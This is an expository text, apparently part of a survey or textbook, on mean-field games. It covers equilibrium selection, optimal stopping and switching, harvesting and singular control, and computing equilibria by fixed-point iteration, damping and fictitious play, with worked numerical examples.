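The smallest and largest equilibria also respond predictably to changes. If a subsidy makes higher states more attractive, neither moves down, but equilibria between them can. In the one-step herd game, raising the reward at A from 1.5 to 2 lowers the share of animals at A in the split equilibrium from about 18% to 13%, because a smaller group is now enough to make A as attractive as B. An analyst who followed only this equilibrium would predict that animals leave a site when it becomes safer.

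History can help determine which equilibrium occurs. Adlakha and Johari study agents who observe the current distribution, assume it will last forever, choose the best policy on that assumption, and revise their policy in the next period. If everyone starts in the lowest state, the population converges to the smallest equilibrium, and if everyone starts in the highest state, to the largest. This prediction requires data on where the population started and a theory of how agents learn, neither of which is part of the definition of equilibrium.

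Small changes can also have large and lasting effects. In the market-share example, never upgrading is an equilibrium only if an upgrade costs more than about 0.491. If the cost falls from 0.50 to 0.49, that equilibrium disappears, leaving only the low one, with an average level of about 0.29. If the cost then returns to 0.50, the low equilibrium still exists, so firms that have started to upgrade have no reason to stop. A derivative like the one Huang and Ma calculate describes small movements of a single equilibrium and doesn't predict such a jump.

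Guo and Laurière list how to select among several equilibria as an open problem. Optimisation algorithms can find different equilibria from different starting points, but this doesn't show which one a real population, or even a large finite game, will approach.

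## Stopping, repeated switching and intervention

The cut-off in the reset model divides the state space into a region where the agent waits and a region where it acts. Similar boundaries describe the best response when an agent can leave the game for good (optimal stopping), move back and forth between regimes at a cost (optimal switching), or shift its own state (impulse or singular control).

### Stop now or continue

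An agent in a stopping problem has only one decision to make, which is when to leave. Let μₜ be the distribution of the agents still in the game, f the running cost and ψ(s) the cost of leaving from state s. For a fixed flow, the Bellman equation is

Vₜ(s) = min { ψ(s), f(s, μₜ) + Σ P(s′ | s) Vₜ₊₁(s′) }

The agent leaves where the left-hand term is smaller. Agents who leave don't come back, so the total mass of μₜ falls over time instead of staying at 1.

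In continuous time, the value function satisfies a differential equation in the region where the agent stays. This is a free-boundary problem, because solving the equation requires knowing the region's boundary, which itself depends on the solution.

Take a firm whose profit x per unit of time moves at random, with no trend and a variance of σ² per unit of time. The firm discounts at rate r and may close for good at no cost. While it is open, its value V satisfies

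rV(x) = x + (σ²/2)·V″(x)

When profits are very high, closing is unlikely to happen soon, so the value must be close to x/r. This leaves solutions of the form V(x) = x/r + A·e^(−kx), with k = √(2r)/σ. Two conditions at the boundary determine the constant A and the closing level b. V(b) is zero because a closed firm is worth nothing. The slope V′(b) is also zero, because with a positive slope the firm would gain by waiting slightly longer. These conditions give b = −1/k. With r = 0.08 and σ = 1, the firm stays open until it is losing 2.5 per unit of time, because profits may recover and it can't reopen. If competitors reduce its profit by a constant amount c, it closes when x falls to c − 2.5.

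Stopping doesn't have to end the game. In *Mean field games with option to buy information* (D'Auria and Fischer, 2026), agents don't know some fixed feature of their environment and can pay once to learn it. The fee plus the average cost of continuing as an informed agent replaces ψ. For example, if the fee is 1 and two equally likely hidden states lead to later costs of 2 and 6, buying has an expected cost of 5. The agent delays buying while waiting has a lower expected cost.

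The boundary can also be a date instead of a state. Firoozi, Pakniyat and Caines (2018), in *A Class of Hybrid LQG Mean Field Games*, study agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Under their conditions, the best stopping time depends only on the model's parameters, so all agents in a subpopulation stop at the same time.

### When no pure equilibrium exists

Stopping games in which players dislike crowds may have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. Suppose new players arrive at rate 1, and each player already there drops out for outside reasons at rate 1. If nobody chooses to leave, the population m settles at 1. Players receive a payoff of 0.6 − m per unit of time while they stay, and 0 if they leave.

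If everybody stays, the running cost is 0.4 and each player would rather leave. If everybody leaves on arrival, the place is empty and a player who stayed would gain 0.6 per unit of time. All players are in the same state, so under a deterministic policy based on the state they either all stay or all leave, and neither outcome is an equilibrium.

At m = 0.6, staying and leaving are equally good. To keep the population there, players must leave voluntarily at a rate v that makes departures match arrivals. This requires 0.6·(1 + v) = 1, so v = 2/3. Leaving at a fixed age of about 0.92 would have the same effect without randomness, but the policy would then have to depend on age as well.

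Bertucci (2017), in *Optimal stopping in mean field games, an obstacle problem approach*, bases a general theory on such leaving rates. In the model, players move at random through a region of space, and the leaving rate can vary by location. The table shows the possible cases for three separate sites, each with the arrivals and dropouts described above.

| Running cost | Voluntary leaving rate | Population | Cost in equilibrium |
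| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m − 1.2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| m − 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| m + 0.1 | infinite (all leave at once) | 0 | 0.1 for anyone who stayed |

Bertucci calls an equilibrium of this kind a mixed solution. Nobody leaves voluntarily where staying is strictly better, and the remaining players' running costs must sum to zero over the region where leaving is optimal. In the table, this second condition holds at the second site because the running cost is zero and at the third because nobody remains.

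Bertucci also gives an example with no pure solution, but it depends on how players resolve ties. The definition of a pure solution there requires everyone to leave wherever leaving is optimal, even if staying is just as good. In the example, when nobody leaves, the two options tie at a single point and staying is better everywhere else. Players at that point must then leave, which thins the crowd and makes staying strictly better everywhere, so nobody has a reason to leave. Under the ordinary definition of equilibrium, however, "everyone stays" would qualify, since it is a best response to the crowd it produces. The example with a cost of m − 0.6 doesn't depend on ties in this way.

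Bertucci proves that a pure equilibrium exists if players prefer company, but there may be more than one. In one example, staying costs 1 per unit of time when the region is empty and −1 when nobody leaves, so everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria. There is at most one mixed solution when the cost of staying strictly increases with the crowd, in the Lasry-Lions sense, and the cost of leaving doesn't depend on the crowd.

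### Choosing how many remain

Bouveret, Dumitrescu and Tankov (2018), in *Mean-field games of optimal stopping*, reach existence by a different route. Their unknown is the flow of agents who remain, instead of the rule by which they leave. In discrete time, let μₜ(s) be the mass of agents who are in state s at step t and decide to continue. A flow is feasible if

μₜ₊₁(s′) ≤ Σ μₜ(s) P(s′ | s)

for every state s′ and step t, and if μ₀ is no larger than the initial distribution. The right-hand side is the mass that arrives in s′, and any shortfall on the left consists of agents who leave there. The ratio of the two sides gives the probability of staying, so each feasible flow corresponds to a randomised stopping rule.

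In this formulation, the constraints are linear in μ, and so is the total reward for a fixed population, so finding a best response is a linear programme. Any mixture of two optimal flows is also optimal. For example, if "everyone stays" and "everyone leaves" are both optimal, so is a flow in which 60% stay. The sets of best responses are therefore convex, and a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces gives an equilibrium, which Bouveret and colleagues call a relaxed equilibrium. Their existence theorem requires rewards to depend on the population through finitely many averages, so it doesn't cover a reward that depends on the exact density at each point.

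They also show when randomisation is unnecessary. If the reward for leaving is zero, the running reward is never positive in the region where an agent can't expect to gain by staying. If the running reward is strictly negative throughout that region, staying there reduces an agent's total reward, so every agent leaves on entering it. Agents can remain in the region only where the running reward is zero, as at the second site in the table.

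Bouveret and colleagues doubt the step of Bertucci's existence proof in which an approximate solution converges to an exact one. Bertucci's stated convergence is too weak to show that the limit satisfies the condition on total running cost. The gap looks easy to close in the stationary case, because Bertucci's estimates bound both the size and the steepness of the population density. In a bounded region, these bounds imply the stronger convergence that the step needs.

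A game can have more than one relaxed equilibrium, but they all have the same value if the reward falls as a suitable average of the remaining population rises. Bouveret and colleagues describe such games as wars of attrition, in which each departure encourages the others to stay, and contrast them with preemption games such as bank runs, in which each departure encourages further departures. They left open whether a relaxed equilibrium gives an approximate equilibrium among finitely many players. A later work with the same main title, *Mean-field games of optimal stopping* (2023), proves such a result for randomised stopping.

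### Entry, exit and the band of inaction

An agent that can reverse its decision at a cost has two switching boundaries instead of one. Suppose each firm in an industry is either active or idle, and its business conditions are described by a number x between 0 and 1. Each period, x has a 20% chance of being redrawn uniformly from that range. An active firm earns x − m, where m is the share of firms that are active, and an idle firm earns nothing. Opening and closing each cost 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9.

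Let G(x) be the advantage of being active in the current period, including all later effects but not the cost of switching now. An idle firm opens if G(x) exceeds 0.5, and an active firm closes if G(x) is below −0.5. Otherwise, the firm stays as it is.

Now let D(x) be the value of starting the period active instead of idle. Within the band D equals G. Above the band D is 0.5, because an idle firm can catch up by paying the opening cost, and below it D is −0.5 for the corresponding reason. The Bellman equation then gives

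G(x) = x − m + 0.9·[0.8·D(x) + 0.2·D̄]

where D̄ is the average of D over new draws of x. If half the firms are active, the problem is symmetric around x = 0.5 and D̄ is zero. Putting D = G inside the band gives

G(x) = (x − 0.5) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = (x − 0.5) / 0.28

This reaches 0.5 at x = 0.64 and −0.5 at x = 0.36. An idle firm at x = 0.6 stays idle although it could earn 0.1 per period, and an active firm at x = 0.4 stays open although it loses 0.1 per period.

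After a new draw, an idle firm opens with probability 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and an active firm closes with the same probability, so the shares balance with half the firms active. The table shows the results under other assumptions about m.

| Assumed active share | Close below | Open above | Resulting active share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

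When the industry is more crowded, both cut-offs rise and fewer firms are active. The resulting share falls as the assumed share rises, so there is only one stationary equilibrium.

The mean field must include each firm's regime as well as its conditions, because firms at the same x may behave differently. A firm at 0.6 is active if its conditions last entered the band at 0.7, and idle if they last entered it at 0.3. Economists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis. In equilibrium, half the firms within the band are active.

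The band is narrower when conditions last longer, because a firm that opens has more time to recover the cost. If the chance of a new draw falls from 20% to 10%, the cut-offs are about 0.41 and 0.59. If profit instead moves continuously, as in the example of the closing firm, even a tiny cost creates a noticeable band, because random movements around a single cut-off would trigger endless switching. For small costs, the half-width is roughly the cube root of 1.5·K·σ², where K is the cost of each switch. With σ = 1, a cost of 1 gives a half-width of about 1.2, and a cost of 0.001 still gives about 0.11.

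Such switching can arise between two large rivals. Li and Ludkovski (2018), in *Stochastic Switching Games*, study two firms competing for market dominance. Each pays to shift dominance in its own favour when a randomly moving factor, such as an exchange rate, crosses that firm's threshold. The levels of this factor at which one firm would act must not overlap with those at which the other would immediately reverse the move, or the two would switch infinitely often in an instant. Each firm also anticipates its rival's reaction, unlike a firm in a mean-field game.

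### A race with several levels of effort

In the race that Liang and colleagues study, the cost of changing effort creates a band of inaction between any two effort levels. Competitors can't stop working altogether, because every available level has a positive chance of finishing. The reward R(ρ) falls with the share ρ of competitors who have already finished.

As the race may have no pure equilibrium, Liang and colleagues first solve an easier version. Competitors there choose the rate π at which they move from level k to level j, and receive a bonus for randomness, called entropy, with weight η. The part of the Bellman equation that contains π is

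π·(Vⱼ − Vₖ − gₖⱼ) − η·(π log π − π)

where gₖⱼ is again the cost of the move. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best rate:

π = exp((Vⱼ − Vₖ − gₖⱼ)/η)

The bonus blurs the edges of the band, and a smaller η makes them sharper.

| Gain from moving, minus its cost | Rate with η = 0.5 | Rate with η = 0.1 | Rate with η = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
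| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 148 |

Each competitor now has a unique best response that varies continuously with the population's progress, so Schauder's theorem gives an equilibrium for every positive η. Liang and colleagues prove that these equilibria converge to a relaxed equilibrium of the original race as η goes to zero. The relaxed equilibrium is a probability distribution over whole histories of effort, each of which is a best response. Some competitors may start fast and slow down while others start slowly and speed up, and both groups have the same expected payoff.

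The Lasry-Lions condition holds here if R is convex, meaning that the reward falls by less with each further place down the ranking, as in a scheme that pays 100, 50, 30 and 20. Convexity makes the equilibrium with entropy unique. If R is strictly convex, all relaxed equilibria of the original race have the same path of ρ, although competitors may produce that path in different ways.

*Major-Minor Mean Field Game of Stopping* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same technique to games in which one player is large enough to affect all the others. The large player's random state acts as a common shock to the small players. The small players' best responses form convex sets, as in the linear programme above, but the combined map loses this convexity when the large player's problem has ties. An entropy bonus for the large player removes the ties, and letting the bonus's weight go to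 zero gives a relaxed equilibrium of the original game. The proof covers discrete time and a large player with finitely many states.

### When to harvest a forest

Impulse control means making the state jump occasionally, at a fixed cost each time. The reset model is an example in discrete time, and a much older example is forestry, which goes back to Martin Faustmann's work of 1849. *Competition versus Cooperation* (Christensen, Neumann and Sohr, 2021) turns the forestry problem into a mean-field game. The volume of wood in a forest grows at random until the owner harvests it, at a fixed cost K, and the forest restarts from a low volume y₀. The owner's income depends on the amount of wood sold and on the average harvesting rate z of all owners.

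Suppose the owner sells the wood at a price p(z) and harvests whenever the volume reaches y. Let ξ(y) be the expected time to grow from y₀ to y. The owner's long-run average reward and the population's harvesting rate are then

[p(z)·(y − y₀) − K] / ξ(y) and z = (y − y₀) / ξ(y)

An equilibrium is a threshold y that maximises the first expression when z is the rate that y produces. Finding an equilibrium is therefore a fixed-point problem in one variable.

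Christensen and colleagues assume that a forest's average growth speeds up at first and then slows down as space runs out. They prove that when the price p is fixed, a unique threshold maximises the reward, and this threshold rises with K/p. They also prove that beyond the threshold with the highest yield, waiting longer reduces the harvesting rate. If more harvesting lowers the price, the lower price makes each owner wait longer, which reduces harvesting. The best-response map is therefore decreasing and crosses the diagonal only once, so the equilibrium is unique.

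Owners who cooperate choose a common threshold and account for its effect on the price. A model without randomness illustrates the difference. In it, a forest of volume x grows at rate 1 − x, starting from zero. Harvesting costs 0.2 and the price is 1.5 − z.

| | Competition | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume at harvest | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Harvesting rate | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Price | 0.85 | 0.98 |
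| Average reward | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Cooperating owners wait longer to harvest to keep the price up. But the arrangement isn't stable, because at a price of 0.98, a single owner could raise their reward from 0.38 to 0.42 by harvesting at a volume of 0.57.

Christensen and colleagues prove that when income depends on the harvesting rate, the competitive threshold is always the lower one, so competition leads to harvesting too early. When the price depends instead on the overall supply of wood in the market, the order is reversed and competition leads to harvesting too late, though they can no longer guarantee a unique equilibrium. The reversal makes sense if supply includes standing timber, because longer waits increase supply and lower the price.

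### Interventions at random times

If the cost of an intervention is proportional to its size, with no fixed part, an agent has no reason to combine small corrections into a large one. The best policy is to make tiny corrections whenever the state reaches one of two boundaries, just enough to keep it from crossing. This is called singular control. The agent must be able to act at any moment, but in practice a firm may have to wait for an inspection, a permit or a buyer.

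The October 2026 paper *Stationary Ergodic Mean-field Games of Constrained Singular Controls* allows agents to intervene only at random times, which arrive at an average rate λ. At each opportunity, an agent outside the two boundaries moves to the nearer one, and an agent between them does nothing. The boundaries no longer confine the population, because an agent's state can cross them between opportunities.

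The paper derives the resulting stationary distribution explicitly. Its theorems assume that the state tends to return to a middle range. In the simpler case without this tendency, the density is flat between the boundaries and falls off outside them as e^(−√(2λ)·d/σ), where d is the distance to the nearest boundary. If the boundaries are 1 apart and σ = 1, agents spend half their time outside them when λ = 2 and a sixth when λ = 50.

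The agents interact through a single number θ, such as a market price that depends on average productivity. Both boundaries fall continuously as θ rises, so the explicit distribution gives a continuous best-response map in one variable. The paper proves that this map has exactly one fixed point. In the paper's application, firms invest in productivity and can partly reverse the investment, but only when an opportunity arises.

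## Fixed-point iteration

After proving that a game has an equilibrium, or that it has only one, we still have to find it. In the forestry model the unknown is a single number, but in most models it is a flow with hundreds of entries. The most direct way to look for that flow is to apply the best-response map repeatedly. Guo and Laurière trace the method in mean-field games to early work by Guéant, Lasry and Lions.

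### One round

The procedure starts from a guess ν⁽⁰⁾ for the flow, such as the flow that results when everyone picks actions at random. Each round has three steps.

1. Solve the Bellman equation backward from the last step, with the flow held at ν⁽ᵏ⁾. This gives the value of every action in every state at every step.
2. Choose a policy that takes only actions with the highest value. If several actions tie, a fixed rule decides, for example "take the first on the list" or "split evenly".
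3. Run the forward equation from the initial distribution under this policy. The result is the next flow, ν⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

A round takes little computation. With ten states, two actions and fifty steps, the backward and forward passes each take about 10,000 multiplications.

Exploitability measures how good a policy is. It is the most one agent could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps to the policy. Computing it takes little extra work, because the next round computes the best response to the policy's flow anyway. In the five-period distancing model, three applications of the map were enough to find and confirm the equilibrium. The first policy has an exploitability of about 0.08, because healthy people keep their distance in the fourth period, when the risk no longer justifies it. The second policy has an exploitability of zero.

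### The contraction condition

Suppose a change in the assumed flow changes the best response by at most c₁ times as much, and a change in the policy changes the resulting flow by at most c₂ times as much. One round of the iteration then multiplies the distance between any two flows by at most c₁c₂. If c₁c₂ < 1, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem the iteration converges to the unique equilibrium from any starting guess, and the error after n rounds is at most (c₁c₂)ⁿ times the initial error.

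The horizon enters through c₂, because a change of policy at an early step affects the population at every later one. For finite models with steps 0 to T, Guo and Laurière use the bound

c₂ = Σ (L + |S||A|)ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, T

where L measures how strongly the transition probabilities depend on the population, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Even with two states, two actions and L = 0, this is 341 for five periods and about 4 × 10²⁹ for fifty. With five periods, a change of 0.1 in the flow could then change the probability of an action by no more than 0.0003. These are worst-case figures, and the true sensitivity is usually far lower. Guo and Laurière also point out that some continuous-time models have enough additional structure for a contraction argument to cover any horizon.

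The phone-company game with crowding shows the real effect of the horizon and of the strength of interaction. Let a customer's running cost be λ times the company's market share, plus α²/2 for switching at rate α. Company 0 starts with a share of ½ + x₀, where the lead x₀ is small enough for its square to be negligible. If customers expect the lead to follow a path x(t), the value difference between the companies at time t is 2λ times the integral of x from t to T. Customers switch in response, and the lead shrinks at half that rate. The new path is therefore

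x_new(t) = x₀ − λ ∫₀ᵗ ∫ₛᵀ x(r) dr ds

The double integral grows with the square of the horizon, so doubling T has the same effect as making λ four times as large. The map is a contraction in the supremum norm if λT² < 2. An exact calculation with the eigenvalues of the integral shows that the iteration converges over a slightly wider range, λT² < π²/4 ≈ 2.47.

The table shows the value difference at time 0, divided by the initial lead, for λ = 1. In the first round, customers expect the lead to stay constant.

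| Round | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 7.20 |
| 4 | 1.49 | −6.62 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 15.78 |
| Equilibrium | 1.52 | 1.93 |

With the longer horizon, customers who expect a lasting lead switch so fast that the lead reverses. Customers who expect the reversal then switch the other way, and each swing is larger than the last. The game satisfies the Lasry-Lions condition and has exactly one equilibrium at either horizon, so uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the iteration converges.

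### The reset model

In the stationary reset model, each round starts from an assumed average risk z, finds the best cut-off given z, and computes the long-run average risk Γ(z) that this cut-off produces. Huang and Ma solve for the equilibrium directly instead of iterating. The iterates below come from a separate calculation using their equations, with running cost x·(0.2 + z), discount factor 0.9 and reset cost 0.5. With these values, the equilibrium average risk is 0.346.

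| Round | Assumed average | Best cut-off | Resulting average | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.298 | −0.048 |
| 2 | 0.298 | 0.565 | 0.371 | +0.025 |
| 3 | 0.371 | 0.448 | 0.336 | −0.010 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.501 | 0.351 | +0.005 |
| 5 | 0.351 | 0.478 | 0.344 | −0.002 |

The errors alternate in sign because Γ is decreasing. Agents who expect a risky population will reset early, which makes the population safer than they expected. Near the equilibrium, the slope of Γ is about −0.45, so each round removes a little more than half of the error.

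If the initial guess is instead an average of 1, the iteration alternates between 0 and 1 forever. When agents expect an average of 1, they all reset in every period, so the average is 0. When they expect an average of 0, nobody ever resets, and the average is 1 again.

The boundary lies at an assumed average of about 0.911, where an agent at level 0 is indifferent between resetting and waiting. Just below it, the cut-off is slightly above 0. Agents wait for one period after each reset, move to a random level and reset again, so half of them are at 0 and the other half average 0.5, which gives a population average of 0.25. Just above 0.911, agents at 0 also reset and the average drops to 0. This jump puts the model just outside the conditions of Huang and Ma's existence theorem, although the equilibrium at 0.346 exists.

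Γ isn't a contraction below the jump either. Agents never reset if they expect an average below about 0.1056, so Γ equals 1 there. At an assumed average of 0.1101, Γ has fallen to 0.70, a drop about 66 times as large as the increase in the assumed average. But Γ maps the interval from 0.25 to 0.404 into itself and multiplies errors there by at most about 0.81, so Banach's theorem applies on that interval. Except in a tiny range at the lower edge, every guess between 0.106 and 0.911 reaches the interval within two rounds and then converges. Guesses below 0.106 or above 0.911 end in the cycle.

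A slightly higher reset cost removes the cycle. At 0.55, no average leads everyone to always reset. Starting from 1, the iterates are about 0.25, 0.44, 0.33, 0.38 and 0.35, settling near 0.36.

### Why finite models are harder

In the reset model, a small change in the assumed average usually moves the cut-off a little and affects only the few agents close to it. In a model with finitely many states and actions, a small change in the flow usually does not change the best response. But when actions are tied for best in a state, a small change can alter the action of every agent in that state.

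In the simplest case, each agent goes left or right and prefers the less crowded side. If agents expect 50.1% of the population on the left, they all go right. In the next round they expect everyone on the right, so they all go left, and the population keeps switching sides forever. An initial error of 0.1 percentage points grows to 50 points in one round and stays there. The exploitability is 1 at every round, because a single agent that deviated would be alone on its side. The iteration finds the equilibrium only if it starts at exactly 50–50 and the tie rule splits agents evenly.

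In *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cui and Koeppl prove that this sensitivity is general. Their theorem covers games with finitely many states, actions and steps, and assumes that the rule for choosing a best response can produce only finitely many policies. Both tie rules above meet this assumption. Under these conditions, a best-response map that isn't constant is not Lipschitz continuous, so it can't be a contraction.

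If only finitely many policies can occur, only finitely many flows can result from them. The set of possible assumed flows is connected, and a continuous map from a connected set to finitely many points must be constant. The map from assumed to resulting flows therefore jumps somewhere unless it is constant. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that picks a different mixture of actions at each tie, but in the left-right game such a rule could change the response only at exactly 50–50, so the jump would remain.

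As Cui and Koeppl note, a map's iterates can converge even if the map isn't a contraction. With finitely many possible policies, the iteration must eventually return to a flow it has already produced, and from then on it repeats itself. If it repeats a single flow, it has found an exact equilibrium; otherwise it cycles among several flows.

In the distancing model, the iteration can converge or cycle, depending on the version. In the five-period version, every flow within three percentage points of the equilibrium flow has the same best response, so one more round from any of them leads to the equilibrium. In the stationary version with discounting, the equilibrium lies exactly at the cut-off of 12.8%. The iteration alternates between infected shares of 0 and 62.5%, provided that a few infections always remain to restart the spread.

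Fixed-point iteration leads straight to a strict equilibrium, where every other action is worse by some margin in every state, if the initial guess is close enough. If actions tie and the equilibrium requires a mixed policy, a rule that always picks one best action can't produce it. Cui and Koeppl ran 10,000 rounds on the left-right game, a version of rock-paper-scissors and the epidemic game from which the distancing model derives, and found that the updates could cycle. In a larger game with taxis, where a neural network approximated the best response, the policy alternated between two modes, as in the left-right game. Guo and Laurière report similar oscillations in simulated crowds. The usual remedies are to average successive flows or to smooth the best response.

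### Games in which plain iteration converges

Some games don't need these remedies, even without the Lasry-Lions condition. In *Iterative Schemes for Markov Perfect Equilibria* (2025), Höfer, Laurière and colleagues study games with finitely many identical players in continuous time. Players move between finitely many states at rates they choose, and the cost is strongly convex in the rate α, for example α²/2. They solve for a rule that gives a player's rates for every date, every state the player can be in and every possible distribution of the other players. In each round, one player computes the best response to the others' current rule, and everybody then adopts it. Höfer and colleagues prove that this iteration converges to the game's unique symmetric equilibrium from any starting rule and for any horizon.

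The proof exploits the direction of time. The value of a situation at time t depends only on what the others do after t. Since the rule covers every possible distribution, there is no forward equation to solve. If mₙ(t) is the squared distance between the value functions of two successive rounds, then

mₙ₊₁(t) ≤ c ∫ₜᵀ mₙ(s) ds

for some constant c. Repeating the integral n times gives a bound proportional to (CT)ⁿ/n!, where C is another constant. The factorial eventually wins whatever the horizon. With CT = 10, for example, the factor rises to about 2,800 in the tenth round, falls below 1 by the twenty-fifth and is about 10⁻⁸ by the fortieth.

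Höfer and colleagues explain the contrast with discrete time by the limit on how fast players can move. In continuous time, a player can't move to another state with certainty in an instant, because that would take an infinite transition rate and high rates are penalized. The whole population therefore can't jump from left to right instantly. The same games in discrete time have a unique equilibrium of this kind only if the time step is short enough.

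Stiffness can't be the whole explanation, because the phone-company game has the same convex cost and its iteration still diverges at T = 2. That happens when customers expect a fixed path for the market shares, as in the earlier table. If they instead expect the other customers to follow a rule that responds to the current shares, starting with the rule "never switch", the value difference at time 0, again divided by the initial lead, is 4.00, 1.28, 2.17 and 1.86 in the first four rounds and approaches the equilibrium value of 1.93. An overshoot no longer reinforces itself, because customers expect the others to slow down as the lead disappears.

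This stability requires a much larger rule, which for four states and 100 other players has to cover 707,404 situations at each date, compared with four for a policy against a fixed path. The bounds in the proof also get worse as the number of players grows, so the theorem doesn't establish convergence in the infinite population. It couldn't do so in general, because a mean-field game without monotonicity may have several equilibria even though each finite game in this class has only one.

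In a second case, games with strategic complementarities, the best-response map is increasing, so iterates that start from the lowest possible flow can only rise and must converge. In the market-share version of the reset model, where falling behind does less harm when rivals have also fallen behind, iteration from an average of 0 gives 0.267, 0.290 and 0.292, close to the lowest equilibrium. Iteration from 1 stays at 1, the highest equilibrium. There is another equilibrium in between, near 0.99, but iteration from nearby guesses moves away from it because the map magnifies errors there. An analyst who tries only one starting point could easily miss that the game has several equilibria.

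### Reasoning, learning or computing

Höfer and colleagues write that iterative methods offer "a concrete procedure for equilibrium formation". This suggests that the rounds might describe how people reach an equilibrium, as well as how an analyst calculates one.

People might go through the rounds in their heads. In the reset model, somebody who expects an average risk of 0.5 uses a cut-off of 0.29. Somebody who expects everyone else to reason that way predicts an average of 0.298 and uses a cut-off of 0.565. Economists call a person who stops after k such rounds a level-k reasoner. Five rounds bring the predicted average to within 0.002 of equilibrium, but each round requires solving a Bellman equation and computing the population's long-run distribution. People would also need to agree on where to start, because a starting guess above 0.911 never leads to the equilibrium.

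People can also stop at different rounds. In the left-right game, each extra round of reasoning switches a person's choice to the other side. If half the population stops after an odd number of rounds and half after an even number, the two sides are equally full, and the population is in equilibrium even though no one's forecast was right.

The rounds could also be successive days or seasons, with people responding in each one to what happened in the previous one. This fits a game that restarts every day, such as commuting, if people can observe the whole flow and all revise their plans at once. If only some revise on a given day, the swings are smaller than the iteration predicts.

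It fits the stationary reset model less well, because each round there assumes that the population has fully settled before anyone reconsiders. Suppose instead that agents revise their cut-off every period and expect the current average to last. After a period in which everyone has reset, the average is 0 and nobody wants to reset. One period later the average is 0.5, and agents above a level of 0.29 start to reset again. The average never returns to 1, although it does in the iteration, so the iteration's cycle between 0 and 1 is an artefact of the assumed timing.

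Huang and Ma prove that the population converges to its stationary distribution for a given cut-off. Their proof shows how risk levels settle, but not how people would find the equilibrium cut-off.

Much applied work does not explain how agents reach equilibrium. Buhai (2025), in *Wage Dispersion, On-the-Job Search, and Stochastic Match Productivity*, models workers who search for better jobs and firms that set wages, and describes the stationary equilibrium as the counterpart of a rational-expectations equilibrium. Buhai uses a contraction argument only as intuition for why the equilibrium is unique, and proves uniqueness using monotonicity. Buhai also compares the equilibrium with data on wages and job changes, which tests the equilibrium but not how agents reach it.

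It is therefore safer to treat fixed-point iteration as a computational method than as a theory of behaviour. A computational method needs no assumption about how people think, because the exploitability of the final policy measures how close it is to equilibrium, however the analyst found it. To use the iteration as a theory of behaviour, the analyst needs evidence on what people expect and how often they revise their plans. Cycles in the iteration are particularly weak grounds for predicting that a real population will oscillate, since they depend on everyone responding fully and at the same moment.

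## Averaging, smoothing and optimisation methods

Plain fixed-point iteration often fails because the whole population responds fully to the latest flow in every round. Most remedies slow this reaction by averaging flows, smoothing the best response or changing the policy in small steps. One method minimises a measure of the distance from equilibrium instead of using fixed-point iteration.

### Damping

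Damped iteration moves only part of the way to the new flow:

ν⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α)·ν⁽ᵏ⁾ + α·Φ(ν⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here Φ is the best-response map and α is an update rate between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives the plain iteration. Damping doesn't change the equilibrium, because a flow that Φ leaves unchanged also stays unchanged under the damped update.

In the reset model with a reset cost of 0.5, plain iteration from an average risk of 1 alternates between 0 and 1 without converging. Damping with α = 0.5 makes the next value the midpoint, 0.5. The best response to 0.5 produces an average of 0.298, so the second round gives 0.399. The next three rounds give 0.362, 0.350 and 0.347, close to Huang and Ma's equilibrium of 0.346. The method converges from any starting guess, because the first round gives an average between 0.32 and 0.59 and every later round at least halves the error. Much heavier damping would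 be a mistake here, since with α = 0.01 each round removes only about 1.5% of the error near the equilibrium.

Guo and Laurière give a general condition under which damping works. Let G(ν) = ν − Φ(ν) be the gap between the assumed and the resulting flow, and suppose that for any two flows

⟨G(ν) − G(ν′), ν − ν′⟩ ≥ m·‖ν − ν′‖²

‖G(ν) − G(ν′)‖ ≤ M·‖ν − ν′‖

with m > 0. Damped iteration then converges to the unique equilibrium for every α ≤ 1 below 2m/M². The first inequality ensures that a small step against G brings two flows closer together, and the second limits how far a step can overshoot.

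In the phone-company game with crowding, plain iteration diverges at a horizon of T = 2. Damped iteration converges there for any step size α below about 0.76, but at T = 10 α must be below about 0.048.

The condition fails when the best response jumps. In the left-right game, where each agent prefers the less crowded side, damping with α = 0.1 leaves the share of agents on the left cycling between 47.4% and 52.6%. A smaller α makes the cycle narrower but does not eliminate it.

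### Fictitious play

Fictitious play removes the oscillation by shrinking the update rate. In round k + 1 the new flow gets weight 1/(k + 1), so agents respond to the plain average of all earlier responses. George Brown proposed the idea for ordinary games in 1951, and Pierre Cardaliaguet and Saeed Hadikhanloo adapted it to mean-field games in 2017.

Suppose that agents in the left-right game first expect everyone to go left, and that they go left when the sides tie. Their first six responses are right, left, left, right, left and right. The average share on the left after each of these rounds is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and 1/2, and after 101 rounds it is 50.5%. The average is the useful output because everyone still goes to the same side in the latest response.

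The average flow gives a policy in which the probability of each action in a state is the share of agents there who take it. If transitions depend on the population, this policy may not reproduce the average flow exactly. In the distancing model, for example, suppose two flows start from 40% infected, and all healthy people go out for two periods in one while none do in the other. The average of the two flows has 36.3% infected after two periods, but the policy recovered from it leads to 34.3%. The discrepancy disappears as the flows approach a common limit.

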